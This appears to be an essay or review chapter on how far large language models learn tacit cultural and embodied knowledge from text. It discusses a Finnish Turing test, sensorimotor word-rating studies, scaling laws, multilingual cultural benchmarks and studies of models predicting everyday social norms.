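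A Turing test is an imitation game with a machine as the outsider. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of their five-minute games when it was instructed to play a particular kind of young person. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) point out that these tests took place in English with American participants, and that the models passed only when researchers gave them an elaborate character to play. They add that other versions of the test have produced different results.

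Segersven and Henttonen therefore ran a test in Finnish. They thought Finnish would be harder for a model because models have much less Finnish text to learn from and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In an earlier imitation game, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had trouble passing as majority Finns. Before the test, the researchers registered their prediction that the judges would spot the model.

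The prediction was wrong. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, each judge questioned another Finn and ChatGPT 5.2. 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. The researchers had described the experiment to the model and let it write its own instructions, rather than writing a character for it.

Many judges looked for colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. One cited a missing comma and the casual verb form "mee". Judges explicitly gave spoken-style language as a reason in 23 assessments, of which only 2 were right and 15 were wrong. In earlier games between people, language had been the most reliable clue. The model had learned the conventions of casual Finnish, which few Finns could list, well enough to mislead lifelong speakers.

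The test was small, however, with only 36 judgements. The researchers measured accuracy as the number of correct judgements minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total, which gives (17 − 16)/36 ≈ 0.03. From the spread they report, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.30 to 0.36. An accuracy of 0.36 would mean that judges who always made a choice were right about two thirds of the time. The game also gave the model the length of the human's reply, so that length would not reveal which reply was the model's, and this may have helped the model.

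Judges did somewhat better when they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories, feelings and tastes. This fits the results of an earlier game with rock climbers, reported in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025). The model got the slang and facts of climbing right, but it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In the Finnish games, however, looking for signs of a body or physical surroundings made no difference to accuracy, though judges did this in only 14 assessments, too few to show much.

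### What models know about the body

Conversation shows only roughly what a model has picked up about bodily experience. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, measured it word by word, using existing ratings of 4,442 words. Thousands of people had judged, for example, how exciting a flower is, how much one experiences it by smelling, and how much through actions of the torso. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

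The ratings covered 18 features. For each model and feature, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no sign of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on features not directly about the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting something is. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement, and all six of these were for GPT-4.

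Xu and colleagues suggest that models may be weak on movement because people seldom describe it, which would be reporting bias again. Another possible explanation is that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Their results cannot distinguish between the two.

Newer versions of a model can narrow the gap considerably. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report of the same project, compared ratings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people's ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none. For vision, agreement rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4, but for actions of the foot and leg it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. GPT-4 had trained on images as well as text, and its biggest gains were on features related to vision, so size alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

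A small amount of suitable data can also make a large difference. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and motor ratings of words. They then measured how closely the model agreed with people about which words are alike in these respects. Agreement rose from 0.19 to 0.72 on English words, and training on Dutch ratings raised the English result to 0.58. The model could learn this without a body because people had supplied the ratings. But when Wu and colleagues trained it on questions and answers instead, its ratings of individual words barely improved. The model may have learned more about filling in this kind of questionnaire than about bodies in general.

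Rating a word on request is also easier than bringing up the right association unprompted. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested both abilities in 21 models in *The Grounding Gap*. To test the second, they asked each model for four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into sensations and actions, feelings and inner states, social matters, and mere word associations, then checked whether models used each type for the same nouns as people did. The best model's correlation with people was only 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models did not do reliably better.

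In the second experiment, models rated nouns on features the researchers named, such as colour or emotion. Here larger models did better, and the best came within about 0.1 of the human level. **Scale improved what models could report when asked, but not what they brought up by themselves.** He and colleagues found a similar gap between knowing a cultural taboo and respecting it when nobody mentions it.

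The cause may lie partly in post-training. *The Zero Body Problem* (2025) found evidence that models can represent sensory content, but that training them to follow instructions may make them less likely to use it in stories. Chlapanis and colleagues found that neither instruction training nor training on images accounted for the whole gap. Some of the gap may not be a fault. When people think of "justice", they can draw on a memory of being treated unfairly, which a model doesn't have.

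### Are statistics enough for meaning?

Agüera y Arcas argues that statistics "do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense." He told LaMDA that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle and it broke, and LaMDA correctly identified "it" as the bottle. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball instead, LaMDA identified the violin as the object that broke. LaMDA had never dropped anything, but the web contains many accounts of people dropping things. He argues that concepts are patterns of correlation and generalisation, and that a network can learn them from text as well as from sight or touch.

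*The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) tests how well models can use patterns to recover meaning without familiar words. The researchers replaced most of the meaningful words in a passage with nonsense and asked models to translate it back. One model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair".

Another passage came from a Reddit post, only days old, in which someone who had bought Dutch breakfast bacon asked whether it was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 first reconstructed the garbled post as a question about whether the flavour enhancer MSG was safe to eat in the United States. When the researchers put back the single word "Netherlands", its version came very close to the original, though with beef instead of pork. This required some knowledge of Dutch food and of what might puzzle a shopper, none of which the garbled passage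 spelled out. These are selected examples, so they show that such recoveries are possible but not how often they succeed.

Denning takes the opposite view, though not in direct reply to Agüera y Arcas. "Words are but symbolic representations of meanings, not the meanings themselves," he says in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*. He concludes that models which only manipulate words cannot know what they are saying.

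Denning's premise is true, but his conclusion has the same problem as his argument about encoding. The word "whispered" is not a whisper, but where people write it depends partly on where they whisper. The examples of the broken bottle and the Dutch bacon suggest that the relations between words reflect a good deal of the relations between things. The results on movement, however, are some evidence for Denning's view.

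Agüera y Arcas's claim is also narrower than it appears, because it covers only what a test could refute. He admits that LaMDA's answer naming a favourite island was made up. A model's description of the smell of rain could be perfect even if its statement that it enjoys the smell is false.

Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, takes a position between the two. He accepts that understanding language requires responding to it reliably, but he thinks the internal process also matters, since a person who gives the right answer without thinking has not understood the question. He also doubts that scale alone can realistically produce humanlike understanding, partly because text leaves out much of the timing, shared attention and cultural setting of real conversation.

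Reliable responses are what matter for describing a culture or acting suitably within it, and whether a model can learn them from text depends on the kind of tacit knowledge involved. Text can clearly carry relational knowledge, and the customer-support study suggests that this includes practices nobody had thought to explain. Text also carries a good deal of information about bodily experience, though least about movement, but no experiment here shows a model acquiring a bodily skill from text.

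The evidence is mixed on collective knowledge, the kind of knowledge that matters most to Denning's argument. ChatGPT 5.2 could pass as a Finn in writing, which would be hard to explain if none of Finland's unwritten conventions had reached its training data. But a written chat with a stranger requires only a small part of what Finns know about living with one another, and older models mostly failed at *taarof* when the scenes were in English.

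## Do larger models know more about the world's cultures?

Larger models usually know more about the world's cultures. In most model families tested, the larger models did better than the smaller ones on questions about other countries' customs, proverbs and myths. But the gains differ greatly between cultures, and models do much better when they choose an answer from a list than when they have to produce one.

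### What scaling laws predict

As developers enlarge a model and its training data, its errors in predicting text shrink in a regular way. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used one in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and L is the average over many tokens. The other symbols are:

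- N, the number of parameters
- D, the number of tokens in the training text
- E, the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, because people don't write predictably
- A and a, which determine how much a small model adds to the loss and how quickly this penalty shrinks as N grows
- B and b, which do the same for a small amount of text

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Suppose a developer trains one model with 7 billion parameters and another with 70 billion, both on the same 1.4 trillion tokens:

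- 7 billion: L = 1.69 + 0.183 + 0.163 ≈ 2.04
- 70 billion: L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The tenfold increase cuts the penalty for size by more than half but the total loss by only 5%, which means the probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises from about 13.1% to 14.4%. A further tenfold increase would reduce the loss by less than half as much, and without more text, no number of parameters would bring it below 1.85. So if developers only enlarged their networks, as in Denning's sentence, they would soon gain very little.

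This formula is about text in general. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for data from measurable statistics of language alone. Because L is an average, writing about a small culture hardly affects it. Suppose one token in 10,000 concerns Ethiopian customs, and a larger model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 2. That would be an enormous improvement, but the overall loss would fall by only 0.0001, about a thousandth of the gain in the example above. The overall loss would be almost the same if the larger model had learned nothing new about Ethiopia. Customs that left no trace in writing don't affect the loss at all, because it is measured only on text.

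A lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers either. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested OPT, an older family of models, on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Between the smallest model and one 240 times larger, the loss fell by 31%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%, which is worse than guessing. Newer models are very good at mathematics, so this wasn't a lasting limit. Researchers therefore have to test a larger model to find out what it knows about a culture.

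### Three ways to ask about a greeting

One of the broadest tests, *CultureForest* (June 2026), has 5,378 questions about everyday customs in 53 countries and regions, including customs around greetings, names, religion and business. The customs come from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide that experts have checked. GPT-4.1 turned them into short scenes, each involving three customs.

In one scene, a young Afghan man at an engagement party in Kabul wants to greet his female cousin in front of relatives he barely knows. He should use his right hand, avoid touching her in this company, and not wink. The researchers wrote four possible greetings. In three, he breaks one of these customs by offering his left hand, touching her shoulder or winking. In the fourth, he puts his right hand on his chest, smiles and keeps his distance.

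The test has three levels of difficulty:

- **Easy:** the model sees all four greetings and picks the best one. Leading models were right 92 to 96% of the time.
- **Medium:** the model sees each greeting separately and judges whether it is appropriate. It gets credit only if all four judgements are right. Leading models scored between 25% (DeepSeek-V3) and 53% (GPT-5.2).
- **Hard:** the model gives its own advice, and a small network trained for this purpose checks it against the three customs. Scores run from −100 to 100, and leading models got between 33 and 60.

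Scores fall from the easy to the medium level partly because the model has to judge all four greetings correctly. If it judges 85% of greetings correctly and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four right only about 52% of the time (0.85⁴). GPT-5.2 could therefore have been right about most of the greetings despite its lower score at the medium level.

Still, the medium level shows that a model can pick the best of four greetings but fail to identify which ones would cause offence. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, picked the best option 80% of the time, but when it judged each option separately, it got all four right in only 0.5% of cases. Tossing a coin for each would have produced about 6%. A model that labels nearly everything acceptable would score this badly, and Gemma3-12B had a similar problem with Persian customs.

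At the hard level, models lost most of their points for what they left out. A reply earns a point for following a custom, loses a point for breaking it, and loses half a point for doing neither. Customs that people may sometimes break count for half as much. GPT-5.2's advice followed the strict customs 66% of the time, broke them 0.5% of the time, and did neither the rest of the time. Other leading models were similarly cautious.

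Some of this neutrality probably doesn't deserve a penalty. Telling the young man to put his hand on his chest and smile is good advice, but the answer would probably count as neutral on winking. An Afghan uncle giving the same advice might not mention winking either, because it would be too obvious. The test therefore partly rewards models for stating what local people leave unsaid.

The questions at the hard level also name the country and ask what would be appropriate. This may be why models rarely broke a custom here, while He and colleagues got offensive replies to most of their disguised requests about taboos.

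### Size and region in CultureForest

The researchers tested several models that come in more than one size. These are their average scores:

| Model | Parameters | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8 billion | 58.6 | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 billion | 94.6 | 50.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 85.6 | 16.4 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 93.0 | 27.7 | 42.3 |
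| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 80.8 | 27.3 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 96.0 | 31.4 | 34.3 |

Larger models did better at every level. But the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did much better at the medium level than the older Qwen2.5, which has 72 billion parameters. So a newer model can outperform a larger one, presumably because of better training. Qwen3.5 also reasoned in writing before it answered, but this probably explains only a little of the difference, because such reasoning generally helped only modestly. Claude Sonnet 4 even did slightly worse with it at the medium and hard levels.

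All the models did much better on some regions than on others. GPT-5.2's scores for its best and worst regions differed by 15 points at the easy level, 46 at the medium level and 83 at the hard level. The hard scale is 200 points wide, so its spread is proportionally about as large as the medium level's. Some of the spread is due to chance, because several countries have only about 50 questions.

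Different models mostly did poorly on the same regions, especially in open-ended answers. They may have been trained on similar text with similar gaps, or the questions about some regions may be harder for everyone. Scores from people who live in those regions would help distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers conclude that larger models are no more even-handed between regions than smaller ones. Their own scores are more mixed. At the medium level, the difference between the best and worst regions grew from 17 to 51 points between the two Qwen3.5 models, but the smaller one did so badly everywhere that it had little room for a difference. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama models the difference shrank, from 45 to 35 and from 44 to 40. At the hard level it shrank in all three families, though only slightly in two of them. **Larger models still treat regions very unequally, but it isn't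 clear that size makes this worse.**

### Knowing a custom and using it

A model can fail a question because it doesn't know a custom or because it doesn't apply it. To separate these causes, *CultureForest* tested each custom individually. It counted a model as knowing a custom only if the model accepted a statement of it and rejected the opposite statement. It then compared questions where the model knew at least two of the three customs with questions where the model knew fewer.

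The two smallest Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, did about equally well whether or not they knew the relevant custom, so their knowledge hardly helped them. Models with 4 billion parameters or more knew more of the customs and also used that knowledge more effectively, doing clearly better on questions where they knew the custom than on those where they didn't.

The researchers also put the three customs directly into the question. This helped every leading model, but all of them still made mistakes. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the benefit stopped growing at larger sizes. GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy at the medium level even though, by the researchers' measure, it knew the fewest customs of any leading model. The researchers conclude that leading models are now limited more by how they use cultural knowledge than by how much they have.

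That conclusion seems plausible, but the measure of knowledge is rough. "Most decisions are made by senior managers" is true of Nepali companies only as a generalisation. A model that is cautious about generalisations might not call such a statement true, and so would appear not to know it.

Models can also reach the right answer through general social sense rather than knowledge of the culture. In one scene at a café in Kyiv, a man asks whether people should greet each other in a particular order. Ukrainians have no such order, so his suggestion is out of place. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected it because it seemed stiff in such a relaxed group, without mentioning any Ukrainian custom. General social sense is useful, but it will mislead a model wherever a custom would surprise an outsider. For example, it might well lead a guest in Iran to accept the first offer of food, which guests there are expected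 to decline.

### Recognising a god and naming one

Researchers can also look for knowledge inside a model. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) did this with mythology. They chose 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, and listed who fills each role in ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish, Chinese and Egyptian. They then tested 18 open models with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters, which anyone can download and inspect.

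Researchers first gave each model sentences such as "Zeus embodies the role of the supreme sky god" and recorded the activity inside the network. A simple program then used this activity to identify which tradition the name belonged to, and it was right 79% of the time on average. Next, the researchers asked the models to choose the right name from ten, one from each tradition, and the models got 67% right. When the models had to supply the name without a list, they got only 26% right.

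Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that models have cultural knowledge but fail to express it. As further evidence, they copied a model's internal activity on a prompt about one tradition into its processing of a prompt about another. When they did this in the last quarter of the network, models often switched to preferring the first tradition's god, so the cultural information inside the network does influence a model's answers.

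But there are several reasons to doubt that models know 79% of these names:

- A program that looked only at the spelling of the names could already identify the tradition 60% of the time.
- Recognising that Ukko is a Finnish name is much easier than remembering that Ukko is the Finnish sky god. Polanyi's witnesses had the same advantage when they picked a nose from a set of pictures.
- The list of ten names had only one from each tradition, so a model could succeed by picking the one that sounded Finnish.
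- The expected answer for the Norse sky god was Thor. A model that said Odin, the chief of the Norse gods, would have lost the point.

The wrong answers also look more like guesses than signs of suppressed knowledge. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. The models probably do have more knowledge than their answers show, as the results from the lists suggest, but the 79% figure makes the gap look larger than it is.

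In all five families that came in several sizes, larger models named more gods correctly. For Llama models, the share rose from 9% at 1.2 billion parameters to 25% at 8 billion. The program that read the network's activity improved less, so the gap between the program and the models narrowed, from 70 points to 63 for Llama. Chelombitko and colleagues estimate that at this rate, even a model ten times larger would be far from closing the gap.

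Larger models were better at both naming the correct answer and choosing it from a list, but they improved much more at choosing, so the gap between the two grew with size in every model family. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, chose the correct answer 52% of the time and named it 20% of the time. Phi-4, with 14 billion, chose it 86% of the time and named it 31% of the time. This matches what Chlapanis and colleagues found with abstract nouns.

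Most tests of cultural knowledge are multiple-choice, so their scores may reflect fairly well what a model can recognise but still overstate what it will mention to someone planning a trip or writing a wedding speech.

### Proverbs in three languages

Knowing a proverb is cultural knowledge, but using it also requires recognizing a situation it fits. *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) tested whether models can do this in Arabic, Japanese and Amharic, which is widely spoken in Ethiopia. In one Japanese question, a teacher checks exam papers twice for misprints before handing them out. The right proverb is "Tap the stone bridge before crossing", and the wrong options include one about the value of experience.

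Haj Ahmed and Grissom tested 14 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. For Google's Gemma 3, model size affected scores differently in three languages. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Gemma 3 parameters | Arabic (%) | Japanese (%) | Amharic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 24.5 | 22.0 | 24.0 |
| 1 billion | 30.0 | 28.0 | 27.8 |
| 4 billion | 50.6 | 55.0 | 30.3 |
| 12 billion | 65.3 | 85.0 | 39.2 |
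| 27 billion | 70.1 | 86.0 | 41.3 |

The largest model scored nearly three times as high as guessing would in Arabic and more than three times as high in Japanese, but it answered more than half the questions wrong in Amharic. Other model families did even worse in Amharic. Qwen 3, for instance, scored 29.6% with 1.7 billion parameters and 30.7% with 32 billion.

The Japanese test has only 100 questions, and some Japanese proverbs have close equivalents in English or Chinese, so the high scores may overstate the models' cultural knowledge. In Amharic, the models may have more trouble reading the language than understanding the culture. An AI model wrote the Amharic scenes, and many failed the researchers' quality checks, but removing those scenes barely changed the scores.

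These results show that increasing a model's size can improve its performance a great deal in one language and hardly at all in another, but they don't show that models know little about Ethiopia.

### Asking in the local language

How much a model seems to know about a culture can depend on the language of the question. Chelombitko and colleagues asked models about each mythology in English and in a living language associated with it. Models did better in English on Greek and Egyptian mythology, but slightly better in Finnish on Finnish mythology and in Chinese on Chinese mythology. This makes sense if models learn about gods from the language most used to write about them. Counting a name as known if the model gave it in either language raised the share of known names by about a third.

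A model may know more in Nepali about Nepal and still score worse in Nepali, because it reads the language less well. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate these effects in about 80 models and 13 languages other than English. They used questions about local culture and questions that have nothing to do with it, and asked both kinds in English and in the local language. Then they calculated

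knowledge advantage = (local − English on cultural questions) − (local − English on other questions)

The second bracket measures how well the model handles the language in general. Subtracting it should leave any advantage that is specific to culture.

Each term is an ability score on a logarithmic scale. In Chinese, models scored 0.44 lower than in English on questions unrelated to culture. A model that answered 70% of these correctly in English would get about 60% in Chinese. On questions about Chinese culture, models scored 0.48 higher in Chinese, which would raise a score of 70% in English to about 79%. The knowledge advantage is therefore 0.48 − (−0.44) = 0.92.

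The models answered questions unrelated to culture better in English in every case shown. Yet they had a knowledge advantage in the local language in 98% of cases. This advantage was large in Telugu and Nepali, but the models' weakness in these languages outweighed it, so they answered even the cultural questions better in English.

Translation may also explain this result. People had translated the questions unrelated to culture from English, while an AI model translated the cultural questions from the local language into English. If questions are a little easier in their original wording, the calculation will show a "knowledge advantage" even when there is none. Native speakers removed poor translations, but a good translation can still lose a hint to the answer. The advantage is so widespread that wording alone may not explain it, but its size is uncertain.

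On cultural questions, larger models tended to do better in the local language relative to English. This trend was steep in Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, gentle in Gemma 3 and nearly flat in Qwen 3. The knowledge advantage grew less steadily and in some families peaked at a medium size. Larger models may therefore have improved mainly at using the local language, which lets them express more of their knowledge. These measures compare two languages within one model, so they don't measure a model's total knowledge.

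Leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most of the cultural questions better in the local language than in English. Five small models (about 7 or 8 billion parameters) that developers had trained further in Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic also did better on these questions in their own language.

### Is it size or data?

Comparing a small and a large model from the same family does not isolate the effect of size. For example, Google trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on about seven times as much text as the 1-billion-parameter version, so some of the improvement on proverbs must be due to the extra text.

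The fairest test of size is to keep the data fixed and change only the number of parameters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, which Held and colleagues ran in 2025 on varieties of English. As the models grew, the performance gap between some varieties widened. The larger models may still have improved on every variety, but speakers of some benefited more than others. Ziems and colleagues point out that unequal data may not be the main cause, although we would expect this pattern if models gain more from extra parameters on varieties with more training text.

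Another comparison keeps the size fixed and changes the data. Aya and Aya Expanse are two generations of models from Cohere, and both come in a version with 8 billion parameters. Aya Expanse, the newer one, had better training in many languages and scored 53.5% on the Arabic proverbs, compared with 44.4% for Aya. Aya needed 35 billion parameters to do about as well (54.5%). In Amharic, the newer training made no difference at 8 billion parameters.

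A larger model can even do worse than a smaller one. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared how well Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters find harmful messages. Their score, out of 100, combines the share of harmful messages a model finds with the share of its flagged messages that are harmful. The larger model's average score was higher on Arabic hate speech and offensive language (65 versus 31) but lower on Bengali racism and threats (33 versus 48).

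We can learn little about cultural knowledge from this comparison, though. The two models come from different releases, and only 48 of the roughly 1,000 messages in the racism test were racist, so a model slightly more inclined to label messages racist could get a very different score. Scores also depended heavily on the prompt. One modelled on anthropologists' methods raised the small model's score in Arabic from 31 to 56. After extra training on examples about Bengali culture, the small and large models scored almost the same in Bengali, 52 and 51.

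The evidence on size comes largely from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, because companies seldom publish the size of their leading commercial models. The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026, and current models may well do better.

Larger models do know more facts about many cultures, so Denning's claim about scale is too strong as a general rule. It is more plausible for cultures with little text to learn from. Gemma 3 gained about 17 points on Amharic proverbs as it grew a hundredfold. At that rate, it would have to become about another 2,000 times larger to match its current score in Arabic. Such extrapolations are unreliable, as the mathematics scores of older models showed, but a developer who wanted a model to understand Amharic proverbs would do better to start by finding more Amharic text.

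## How well do models judge what is socially appropriate?

People judge all day whether it is appropriate to do things like laugh in a lift or eat on a bus. They do this without consulting a rule, and they seldom write their judgements down. A guidebook may explain how to greet people in Kabul, but it is unlikely to cover cases like these. If the critics are right that such knowledge never reaches the written record, models should be bad at making these judgements.

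### Predicting what Americans think

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 everyday behaviours, such as arguing, belching and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 combinations. The study also had 555 American participants, who each rated 50 combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating Americans would give each combination.

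GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings, and were off by 0.68 points on average. Every one of the 555 participants gave ratings that were further from the average than that. GPT-4.5 had the small advantage of being able to use decimals, but even with its estimates rounded to whole numbers it beat 553 people. Three newer models did nearly as well:

| Model | Average error (points) | Participants beaten (%) | Participants beaten after rounding (%) |
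|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1 | 97.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-5 explained slightly more of the variance than GPT-4.5 (91%), although its average error was larger. This can happen when a model ranks behaviours correctly but gives ratings that are too extreme. Claude Sonnet 4 explained the least, at 82%.

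Some of the mistakes are odd. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, while Americans rated it 7.7. The other three models came within about a point of the American rating. But all four rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there as less acceptable. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films often show romance in cinemas but rarely show how it annoys people sitting nearby. Mumbling is generally frowned upon, but it is the most considerate way to talk during a film. Three of the models also rated reading in church far too low, perhaps because they didn't account for people reading hymns and scripture there.

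When one model erred on a combination, the others tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60. The survey causes a little of this, because its averages are slightly off and every model is scored against them. A rough calculation from the survey's margin of error suggests that this accounts for only about 0.1 of the correlation. The rest probably comes from blind spots the models share, which is not surprising because they learned from much the same text.

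### Why beating individuals is easier than it sounds

The models and the people had different tasks. The models predicted an average, while each person gave a single rating of their own.

Suppose five people rate laughing on a bus at 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The average is 6, and their ratings are 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3 points away from it. A model that estimates 5.2 is off by 0.8, which is closer to the average than four of the five people. Yet all five might know exactly what other people think of laughing on buses. The person who answered 9 gave her own opinion, which is unusual. The person who answered 6 did better than the model here, but is unlikely to match the average 50 times in a row.

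The real numbers are similar to these. Each combination had about 40 ratings, and the typical standard error of the average was 0.32 points. Individual ratings therefore had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40 ≈ 2 points, and typically lay about 1.6 points from the average. Any predictor with an average error of 0.68 points would come closer to the average rating than almost every person did.

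GPT-4.5's ratings were about as accurate as the average rating of five or six Americans. The average of n people's ratings is typically off by about 1.6/√n points, which equals GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 when n is between five and six. That is impressive for a system that learned about buses and churches largely from text, but it doesn't mean GPT-4.5 understands American manners better than any American.

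The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) took the opposite view in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, writing that the comparison was rigged in favour of humans because human answers define what is correct. That standard does favour people as a group, but it penalises any individual whose taste is unusual.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but argue that people rating appropriateness report what they think the shared norm is more than their own preference, so they were also estimating the norm. This seems right for belching at a job interview, where few people would consult their own tastes. It also fits Bicchieri's account, in which people follow norms because of what they think others expect. But even if all five bus passengers were estimating the same norm, each would be making a single estimate from their own experience, and averages of many estimates are usually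 more accurate than single ones. The obvious remedy is to ask people to predict the average too, as Strimling and colleagues suggest for future research.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, compared people and models on more equal terms. They asked 2,046 people and 35 models whether they agreed with everyday claims, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up," and whether they thought most people would agree. Each respondent's score combined how often they agreed with the majority and how often they correctly predicted the majority's view. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person, and the best scored higher than 64.5% of people.

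These were mostly older models, and the claims ranged from plain facts to proverbs but did not cover manners. A model also loses points if it correctly predicts the majority view but disagrees with it. Still, the result suggests that the near-perfect record against individual Americans depends a good deal on the form of the test. Within model families, a tenfold increase in parameters went with an average gain of 8.6 percentage points, although in the Llama 2 family the smallest model did best.

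Predicting ratings also shows only that a model can describe a culture. Haggstrom warns against confusing knowledge of norms with an inclination to follow them, and quotes a comparison by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Imperial China chose its officials partly by their essays on Confucian ethics. The essays showed that candidates knew what the examiners wanted to read, but not that they would live by those ethics.

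### The same questions in 90 societies

Americans write a large share of the English text that models learn from, so American norms are probably an easy case. Researchers could test a harder case with the survey in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). In that survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in each of 10 situations) on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

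Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models to estimate the average rating in each society. They used two measures, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose people in four societies rate kissing in a public park, and two models try to predict the results:

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Society D |
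|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 |

The first measure is the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies divided by the standard deviation of the survey averages. Model 1 scores 0.5, meaning its estimates vary half as much between societies as the survey averages do, and Model 2 scores a perfect 1.

The second measure, the pattern, is the correlation between the model's estimates and the survey averages. It shows how well the estimates tell stricter societies apart from more permissive ones. Model 1 scores a perfect 1, and Model 2 scores 0 because its estimates don't help at all in telling them apart.

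The real models did poorly on both measures. The table gives their averages over the 150 scenarios, except in the last two columns, which cover accuracy within each society and are averaged over the 90 societies.

| Model | Size of differences (1 = correct) | Pattern across societies (correlation) | Pattern across scenarios within a society (correlation) | Respondents beaten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
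| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58 |

The differences between societies were less than half as large in all four models' answers as in the survey. The models' correlations with the survey pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variance. Correcting for random noise in the survey and in the models' answers raises the range slightly, to between 0.26 and 0.40.

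The weak correlation between GPT-5's estimates and the real differences among societies is a more serious failing than its underestimate of their size. A forecaster who knows little about a society does best to guess close to the world average, which makes societies look alike. If estimates correlate with the truth at 0.27, their squared error is smallest when the differences between them are about 27% of the real size. GPT-5's differences were 49% of the real size, already too large for such a weak correlation, so enlarging them would have made its estimates worse.

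Within a single society, however, the models were good at telling acceptable scenarios from unacceptable ones. This is weak evidence that they know each society's norms, because societies share many of them. In most places, for example, laughing is more appropriate at a party than at a funeral. A model that gave the same 150 answers for every society would probably still do well on this measure. The American study may have the same limitation, since a model can predict most of what Americans find appropriate by knowing what people in general find appropriate, and a test in one country cannot distinguish general knowledge from knowledge of that country.

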